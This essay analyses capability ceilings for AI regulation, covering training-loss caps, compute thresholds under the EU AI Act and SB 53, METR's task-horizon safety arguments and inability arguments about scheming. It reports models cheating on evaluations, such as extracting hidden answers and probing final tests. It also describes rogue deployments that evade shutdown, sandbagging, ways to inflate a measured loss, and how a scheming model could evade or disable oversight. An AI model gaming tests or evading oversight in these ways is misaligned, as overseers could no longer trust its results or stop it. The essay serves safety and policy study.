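Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and scored 177.4, while an unreleased Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss, 0.238, and a lower score, 175.8. A loss limit of 0.24 on Anthropic's scale would have stopped only the weaker of the two.

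The same drop in loss also does not always come with the same gain in capability. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to Anthropic's strongest internal model in November, loss fell by 0.012 and the score rose by 6.9 points. The gain per thousandth of loss was about four times as large in the first case. Mowshowitz makes a similar observation about OpenAI. Its base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from training done after the base model was trained. A loss limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have barely slowed the company until late 2025.

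Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, not the most. To show that a model is below a capability ceiling, a developer needs to know the most it could do, and a high loss doesn't establish that.

A developer could try to leave a margin by setting the limit so far from danger that no later training could close the gap. The developer would then have to know how much later training can add. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss hardly changed. That rise is larger than the 16.4-point gap between Fable 5, released in June 2026, and Anthropic's best internal model in November. It is also only the largest gain in this small set of models, so later training could add more.

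The index scores also have limits. The reference page *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, and isn't directly comparable with the public one. Fable 5.2, for instance, scores 179.4 on Anthropic's version and 174 on Epoch AI's. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configurations but tested OpenAI's in public ones. This difference could distort a comparison between the companies, but it is a much weaker explanation for a 22-point gap between two OpenAI models.

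### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise a model's loss without making the finished product any worse. Developers usually want high scores, so benchmark designers worry about inflated results. A limit on loss would instead give developers a reason to make their models score worse. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to text that does occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

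A milder trick would defeat most limits. Suppose a developer adds a meaningless token to the vocabulary and makes the model give it a probability of 20% at every step. The real tokens keep their order, but their probabilities fall to 80% of what they were, which adds −ln 0.8, or 0.22, to the loss. That is almost the whole difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer could then block the meaningless token during use, and the model would behave as it did before.

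An auditor would catch that quickly. The methods Kaplan lists are harder to object to because they look like ordinary engineering. A developer could change how quickly the learning rate (the size of each training update) falls at the end of pretraining, add other objectives alongside next-token prediction, or let the format of the test data drift from that of the training data. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so these choices would cost a company very little. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by making the product worse or misreporting the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch a false report.

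Critics disagree about how serious this is. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but accepts that a developer could easily raise it on a given dataset on purpose (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). A company that reports its loss honestly, as OpenAI did before any limit existed, gives useful information, but the figure would become less reliable once billions of dollars depended on keeping it high.

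### Comparing companies

A limit on loss that applies to every company also needs a common scale, and the published figures don't have one. OpenAI's losses run from 0.99 down to 0.73 and Anthropic's from 0.313 down to 0.225, but each company tests on its own data, so these figures don't mean that Anthropic's first model was better than OpenAI's latest.

Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, also affect the loss per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56. A minimum loss of 0.70 per token would stop the second model and allow the first.

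Differences between tokenizers are easy to correct for, as several OpenAI employees replied. Testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters or bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Choosing the test text is harder. Programs written by OpenAI's staff may be easier for OpenAI's models to predict, since the company also selected those models' training data. A common test set would solve this only if it stayed secret from every company in the agreement, because a model trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. An independent tester would probably have to hold the text and run the tests.

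### The push towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that companies that couldn't improve pretraining under a cap would probably train smaller base models and apply much more reinforcement learning to them. They might also move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Kaplan thinks this "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. A mistake in one of them can train a model to pursue the score instead of the task, and more intense training strengthens that tendency.

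Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. In automated alignment audits, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretrained bases behaved better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, and a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. The comparison suggests that a better base helps, but it doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much harm more reinforcement learning would do.

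OpenAI's monitoring study supports both sides, since stronger pretraining helps a model reason without writing out its steps, and reinforcement learning can help it control what it does write. Kaplan concedes the first point but argues that the models used as monitors would improve as well. Neither company has published a measurement showing which danger is greater, so the case for capping pretraining alone is weak.

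*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Kaplan's concern that companies could also get around the cap by spending the waiting time finding better ways to train models, then advancing very quickly once the limit rose. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued that any limit on finished models has this flaw, and said he would rather limit computing power or delay deployment.

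Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add other measures to it. These include an index of capability after all training, including gains from reinforcement learning, and a direct test of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it. He would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people remain involved. Independent evaluators working inside each company would check the results on unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to having such evaluators. He also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses its newest model for AI research.

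The tests of evasion and research speed are hazard-specific, since each comes from a particular account of how things could go wrong. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could also include such tests. So the two scientists disagree about how much to rely on training loss, but neither proposes relying only on a limit on general capability.

### Progress at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how much a cap would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. They ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base version, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear equation to predict its score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index:

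index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the whole period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). If the same relationship held for the leading companies, a loss cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress.

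The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. It also gives similar results whether the test text is code, web pages or a mixture. That weakens one criticism of OpenAI's figures, that newer models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code.

The estimate is much less certain for closed models, as Ivanov says. Their developers may gain more or less from later training than open-weight developers do. The data also come from a period without a cap. Under a cap, companies would move staff and computers from pretraining to everything else, which would probably raise the 6.9. The sample is small, with nineteen models from 18 months, and results changed more when Ivanov looked at a single company's models, although 52% stayed within the margin of error.

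Despite these caveats, the estimate shows that a fixed loss cap would not limit capability permanently. If danger begins 20 index points above the best model allowed today, models with the same loss, gaining 6.9 points a year, would reach it in 2.9 years, or in 2.2 to 4.2 years across Ivanov's interval. Regulators would have to keep tightening the limit, and they would need to know where danger begins to decide how quickly.

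### Limits on computing power

Governments have mostly chosen a cruder measure, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a standard language model, this is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8.3 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count in this calculation.

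The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. A provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

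To rebut the presumption, the provider may submit arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the duties remain. The provider bears the burden of proof, as in a safety case, and its evidence would have to concern what the model can do, since the computing power used to train it raised the presumption.

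Under the Act, the Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It may consider the model's benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of people it reaches. It can also change the threshold as technology improves. A provider whose model is below the threshold therefore avoids the automatic duties, but the Act does not certify that the model is safe.

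机器之心 reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models using a figure ten times higher, 10^26 operations. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SB 53's most demanding duties, including publishing a framework for handling catastrophic risk, apply to developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million.

These thresholds looked safer when capability depended mainly on the size of the training run. On the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, and many with far less. They included models that advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's figure covers reinforcement learning, those models fall outside the American definitions, however capable they are. Many may still exceed the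 EU's threshold.

Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which have contributed so much that training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than loss is. He thinks a company could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in one run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. It would still need enormous computing power for experiments and synthetic data. Since June, Anthropic has urged lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25.

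A lower threshold would help for a while. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. The threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering models of equal ability. As it fell, it would also cover more and more weak models built with older or less efficient methods, unless their providers could rebut the presumption.

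### Using a limit as a trigger

Training loss and computing power are easier to defend as triggers for closer scrutiny than as limits, and neither requires anyone to have imagined the hazard first. A developer can estimate the computing power before training starts, and a regulator can check the estimate against chips, electricity and spending. The model can't lower the figure by underperforming on a test. Loss can be measured only once training has started, but still before reinforcement learning, and a sudden fall could prompt testers to look for abilities they hadn't expected.

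The consequences of error also differ. If a trigger selects a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests, but if a proof of safety wrongly clears a dangerous one, people may die. A measure can therefore be accurate enough for choosing which models to examine but far too inaccurate for deciding which ones are safe.

Suppose 20 models exceed a compute threshold and 2,000 fall below it, and that one in 20 of those above is dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of those below. Models above the threshold are 50 times as likely to be dangerous, so testers should start there. Yet on average there would be one dangerous model above the threshold and two below it. To find those two, testers need a reason other than compute to examine a model, such as a high score on a cyberattack test or a report of misuse. The EU's power to designate smaller models lets regulators act on such evidence.

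## Task length as a ceiling on autonomous harm

Training loss and computing power can help a regulator choose which models to examine, but task length measures more directly what those models can do. It also matches the original idea behind a capability ceiling, that a model unable to keep a day-long plan on track cannot cause a harm that takes a day of coherent work. METR based a safety argument on task length when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and made a similar argument for a successor model three months later. Few other arguments connect a general measure of ability to a conclusion about danger in such explicit steps.

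### How METR measures a task horizon

AI agents often have the skills for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR therefore grades a task by how long it takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new results, explains the procedure. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. The AI then attempts each task six times, and METR counts any run in which it cheats as a failure.

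METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from 100% to 0%, to the model's results. The curve uses the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(ln H − ln t))) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and the slope k sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% task horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also reports an 80% horizon, H₈₀, and the two horizons together give k = ln 4 / ln(H/H₈₀).

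GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes, so k is about 0.83. On this curve, its chance of success is 26% on a task that takes a person eight hours and 8% on one that takes 40 hours.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be far from even. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

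### Whether the tasks can still measure the best models

Time horizons grew quickly after GPT-5 and became more uncertain. METR announced Anthropic's late-2025 result in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*. The next large increase came with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon Cotra puts at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) gave three values, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

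| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | June 2026 | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | June 2026 | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
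| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | June 2026 | over 270 h | not given |

The intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an expanded set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. None takes over 30 hours, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), so the top of Opus 4.6's interval is more than twice the length of the longest task. Cotra, who works at METR, says the human times for long tasks are also more often guesses. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

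GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. A regulator that set a 40-hour ceiling would have passed the model under the standard scoring and failed it under the other two.

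METR has since extended the range it can measure by adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information's coverage, reports that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people, and an error in those estimates directly shifts the horizon.

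*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in the human task times affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. This uncertainty matters more for setting a ceiling, which depends on the horizon itself, than for forecasting the trend. At the latest doubling rate, a model whose true horizon is 2.3 times its measured one is more than four months ahead of its score.

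### The argument METR made for GPT-5

METR considered three ways GPT-5, or a slightly better model, might lead to a catastrophe. The first was automating AI research, which METR defined as making researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise causing a rapid explosion in AI capabilities. The second was rogue replication, in which a model acquires money and computers, keeps itself running and evades attempts to shut it down. The third was sabotaging the developer's work.

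METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max explains what METR thought the first two would require. Checking and correcting AI-written code probably takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold increase in speed would therefore require AI to do nearly all the engineering with very little oversight. Rogue replication would require a model to run complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. For sabotage, METR reasoned that a model that was unreliable on long tasks would be unlikely to mislead its evaluators in a sophisticated way. A horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes seemed far short of these requirements.

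The horizon would mean little if GPT-5 had failed on purpose, or if OpenAI had better ways to bring out its abilities. METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. This review exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. METR also sent OpenAI a list of questions about training and testing. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers increased its confidence that the results were not misleading.

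METR extended its conclusion to "incremental" improvements on GPT-5, meaning any no larger than the step from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. The horizon of o3 was 1 hour 32 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), so that step lengthened the horizon by about half. METR later recognised that this definition of "incremental" was circular, because OpenAI would have to build and measure the next model to know whether it was covered.

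### The forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In its next report, METR replaced this definition with a forecast of the next six months. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and plausible horizons for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then projected each combination forward. It assumed OpenAI might have had a model this good internally 60 days earlier. For each future date, METR took the horizon that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which gave 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It believed most reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours.

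METR considered even a 50% time horizon of 20 hours too short for a model to cause a catastrophe through research automation or rogue replication. A model with that horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer projects, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks, such as building an expert player for a new board game.

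METR also thought that models did worse in practice than on its tasks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In a trial with experienced open-source developers, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI tools from early 2025. METR therefore treated the task horizon as a rough upper bound on what a model could do in the real world. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, because otherwise a limit measured on tidy software tasks would not apply to fraud or evading the police.

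The supporting checks were more thorough than in most safety cases. METR allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt and found little benefit beyond 5 million. Counting successful cheating as legitimate raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Leaving out seven faulty tasks instead raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes, and making both changes raised it to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper bound of 17.4 hours. METR also looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in 81 records of the model's reasoning and found none. However, its automated monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, and METR assumed OpenAI's assurances were true without verifying them.

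These checks are good evidence that the model was below the limit METR had in mind, but the evidence that this limit was below every dangerous level is much weaker. METR assumed that an AI takeover would probably require research automation or rogue replication first, and acknowledged that there might be other paths. It did not assess misuse, persuasion, or chemical and biological weapons, and it left out sabotage this time because it had found it hard to decide which kinds to include. An argument that a model is too weak for two named hazards is useful, but it does not rule out other hazards.

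### How the forecast compares with what happened

The forecast held on METR's standard scoring, but models from two companies came within about two hours of it. METR had projected 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models in April 2026, and meant this as a worst case. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.3 hours in June.

Cotra's experience was similar. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. The working week that Faisal reports for November is about 40 hours.

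METR's check on cheating held up less well than the forecast. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success increased the task horizon by about 40%, too little to change the conclusion. Seven months later, it increased GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at least 24-fold. The task horizon had stopped supporting the safety argument, although nobody had yet shown that the model was dangerous. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

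METR's predictions about the two hazards have held up reasonably well. Its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, discussed by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, is far short of tenfold. But METR also found an easier route to harm in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026 and examined the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), these agents could plausibly start a "minimal" rogue deployment, in which a set of agents runs inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

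This is consistent with the earlier prediction, because starting a small rogue deployment is much easier than surviving on the open internet. But it shows how a limit set with harder routes in mind can leave an easier one open. A minimal rogue deployment is not a severe harm in itself, but it could be the first step towards one.

### From a task horizon to a chance of harm

A 50% horizon is a natural summary of what a model can usefully do. Safety depends much more on the far end of the curve, where success is rare. Suppose that a route to severe harm takes a skilled person 40 hours. GPT-5's curve gives it an 8.4% chance of completing a task of that length, even though its horizon is only 2 hours 17 minutes. If eight copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

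1 − (1 − 0.084)^8 ≈ 50.5%.

On METR's curve of success rate against task length, if 20 copies of GPT-5 independently attempted a task that takes a person a week, the chance that at least one would succeed is 83%. Running 20 copies costs a user little compared with hiring 20 people for a week. A single copy would have a 1% chance at a task that takes a person about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks. A developer who wants to exclude rare disasters would need to know this 1% horizon, which is about 250 times as long as the 50% horizon METR reports.

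METR never tested GPT-5 on a range of 40-hour tasks, so the 8.4% is an extrapolation. It did give GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a stargazing planner and a text-based adventure game. The model and an early version of it failed all ten of their attempts. These failures are compatible with the curve, which gives the model about a 16% chance of success at 20 hours. At that rate, ten independent attempts would all fail about 17% of the time.

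Other evidence suggests that a single smooth curve is a poor guide to this region. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and followed METR's assumption closely elsewhere. A curve fitted to all the tasks may therefore be too shallow beyond 30 minutes, which would make GPT-5's real chance of completing a 40-hour task lower than 8.4%. Results for individual models can also be erratic. A commenter on METR's announcement for Opus 4.5 pointed out that the model had succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours.

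A lack of long tasks can distort the whole fit behind a time horizon estimate. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* measures how well that model does when it answers without writing out its reasoning. The first estimate of the time horizon was 150 minutes. The analysts then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would fail them all. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes.

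### Two curves through the same point

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon:

p(t) = 0.5^(t/H)

A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks. A 40-hour task is 17.5 times as long as GPT-5's horizon, so its chance of success is about 1 in 190,000. Eight tries would barely help, and GPT-5 would need about 130,000 independent tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once.

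METR's curve and Ord's both give GPT-5 a 50% chance of completing a 137-minute task, but their estimates for a 40-hour task differ by a factor of about 16,000. A ceiling stated as a 50% horizon therefore leaves out most of the information a safety argument needs. If Ord's model is right, a developer could allow fairly long horizons and still rule out week-long plans, but if METR's curve is right, a system with the same horizon would have a chance of completing such plans that a determined user could exploit.

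The published 80% horizons fit METR's curve better than Ord's model, at least across many tasks taken together. Ord's model implies that the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 26 minutes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it predicts 52 minutes, and METR measured about 30. Ord's model could still be right about each task taken separately. If some tasks are much riskier per minute than others, the average success rate will fall quickly at first, as the AI fails the risky ones, and then more slowly. Ord's model also assumes a constant failure rate, which becomes less plausible as AIs get better at detecting and fixing their own mistakes.

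### Repeated tries

The calculation for eight copies also assumes that the copies succeed or fail independently, which GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours contradict. If each try had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of eight tries would succeed 99.6% of the time. But GPT-5 failed every time at about a third of these tasks, so eight tries would probably produce a success on only about two-thirds of them. The same may be true of longer tasks. If GPT-5's 8.4% success rate on 40-hour tasks came from an 84% chance at one task in ten and no chance at the others, eight tries at a randomly chosen task would produce a success only 10% of the time.

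This is reassuring if there is only one way to cause the harm. But if there are ten different 40-hour plans, and each has a one in ten chance of being one the model can carry out, the chance that it can carry out at least one is 65%. Someone could find the right plan by trying them all. Variation between tasks therefore makes repeating one plan less dangerous but trying different plans more dangerous. The second effect is a problem for a ceiling on task length, because the ceiling is supposed to cover plans nobody has listed.

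A failed attempt may also alert someone. Suppose each failure has probability d of getting the model permanently shut down, and the model otherwise keeps trying. If p is its chance of success on each attempt, its chance of ever succeeding is p/(p + (1 − p)d). With p at 8.4%, this is 48% if one failure in ten leads to shutdown, and 16% if half of them do. Detection greatly reduces the risk, though a developer who relies on it is making a control argument. It helps less if the copies start together, because all of them may finish before anyone reacts to the first failure.

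By late 2026 the retry example hardly matters for the strongest models, because a model with a time horizon of about 40 hours has an even chance of completing a week-long task on its first attempt.

### Work that differs from METR's tasks

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's main tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a program can check. Its cross-domain study applied the same method to computer use, mathematics contests, science questions, questions about videos, driving and simulated robotics. Horizons grew exponentially in other domains too, but their lengths differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of a day in one domain and a few minutes in another.

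Models did poorly on METR's new tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the internal research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If the two kinds of task were equally long, that gap would match the effect of an 18-fold difference in task length, assuming success falls with length as steeply as it does for GPT-5.

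These figures imply a 50% horizon of around three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a larger gap at 80% success. Horizons that other analysts extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam uses this comparison to criticise forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but it also supports METR's assumption that its horizons overstate what models can do in messy, real-world settings. OpenAI's rates could even overstate how well agents would do on unfamiliar work, since researchers presumably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage.

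For some work, however, METR's horizon understates what agents can do. In its study of models from early 2026, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks. Progress on these projects was easy to verify, as in rebuilding an existing program, making code faster or finding security flaws. On MirrorCode, a benchmark METR made with Epoch AI, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they could finish some that would take a person weeks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so use reinforcement learning easily.

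Whether METR's horizon overstates or understates a model's ability therefore depends on the hazard. Persuading an official to ignore a warning requires judgment about a particular person, and the horizon probably overstates a model's ability to do it. Breaking into a computer gives quick feedback, because an attempted exploit usually either works or doesn't, so the horizon may understate a model's ability there. To be safe, a developer would have to use the longest horizon in any kind of work that could lead to severe harm, but for hazards nobody has identified, the developer doesn't know which kind of work that is.

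### Long harms made of short tasks

METR deliberately doesn't count easily divided work as a long task. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. Long tasks are those like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that only someone who remembers what has already happened can understand. This is a sensible way to measure coherence, but it means that a harm can require an enormous amount of work without requiring a long horizon.

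For example, suppose that searching a large body of code for security flaws would take a person 10,000 hours, and that someone can split the work into one-hour pieces. GPT-5's curve gives it a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task, so it would check about 6,700 of the 10,000 pieces properly. An attacker may need only one serious flaw. Fraud can work in the same way, with a separate short conversation for each victim. A person, an ordinary program or a team of agents can do the dividing. The relevant limit is then the length of the longest piece that nobody can split, which a developer can find only by studying the particular hazard.

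Some harms take a model only minutes, such as when an agent deletes a company's records with one command or a chatbot gives someone the last piece of information they need to poison people. A limit on task length could rule out these harms only if it were a few minutes or less, which would also rule out most of the work people want agents to do. Even if a model could complete only short tasks, its developer would have to address these harms by restricting what the model can access and testing what it tells people.

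## What a misaligned model must be able to do

No practical limit on task length can rule out a harm that takes only minutes, but a model may still need particular abilities to cause it on purpose. Several researchers have argued that a misaligned model would have to understand its own circumstances, plan around its overseers and act without their noticing. A model that lacked any one of these abilities couldn't carry out a hidden plan, so nobody would have to list the possible plans. This approach resembles a capability ceiling, but it limits a few named abilities instead of a general score, and it covers only harm from misalignment.

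Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and how people are testing or using it. Stealth is the ability to evade oversight without raising suspicion. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend.

### Where the claim comes from

Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* describes a model that developers train by rewarding success. The model acquires goals they didn't intend, reasons about how they are training and using it, and strategically deceives them. Such deception would hardly be possible if the model didn't know it had overseers.

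*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) also treats situational awareness as a key condition for such deception, but it describes other failures that do not depend on it. One is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developer didn't want. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it in other situations.

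Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines one kind of misaligned model, which performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later. Such a model must understand the training process and have a goal that extends beyond its current task. That goal is a motive rather than an ability, so a test of ability can't show whether the model has it.

### Inability to scheme and inability to do harm

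Balesni and colleagues turned these ideas into a plan for testing models. They define "scheming" more broadly than Carlsmith does, as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals at any stage of a model's development or use. Under this definition, a model could begin scheming after release because of something in its instructions or in the material it reads.

The basic ability proposed for testing is "scheming reasoning". Given a goal and a strong incentive, the model must be able to realise that someone with opposing goals can use oversight to stop it. It must then be able to choose and carry out at least one response: play along for now, evade or disable the oversight, or change what the other party wants.

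How much a model's ability to scheme matters depends on whether anyone can see its reasoning. A model may write its scheming in plain language, disguise it in text that looks innocent, or scheme without writing anything. A developer can catch scheming written in plain language by reading the output. Unwritten reasoning is the most worrying kind, and GPT-6 Astra can already do some tasks without writing its reasoning down.

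Balesni and colleagues break the risk into three factors:

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

A scheming inability argument aims to show that the model probably can't scheme. A harm inability argument aims to show that the model couldn't do unacceptable damage even if it schemed and nobody tried to prevent the damage. A model can have one inability without the other. It might be a convincing liar with no dangerous skills, or it might be an expert at breaking into computers but fail to recognize that it needs to hide what it is doing. The remaining factor is whether the model would choose to scheme, and Balesni and colleagues do not think developers can yet base a safety case on that.

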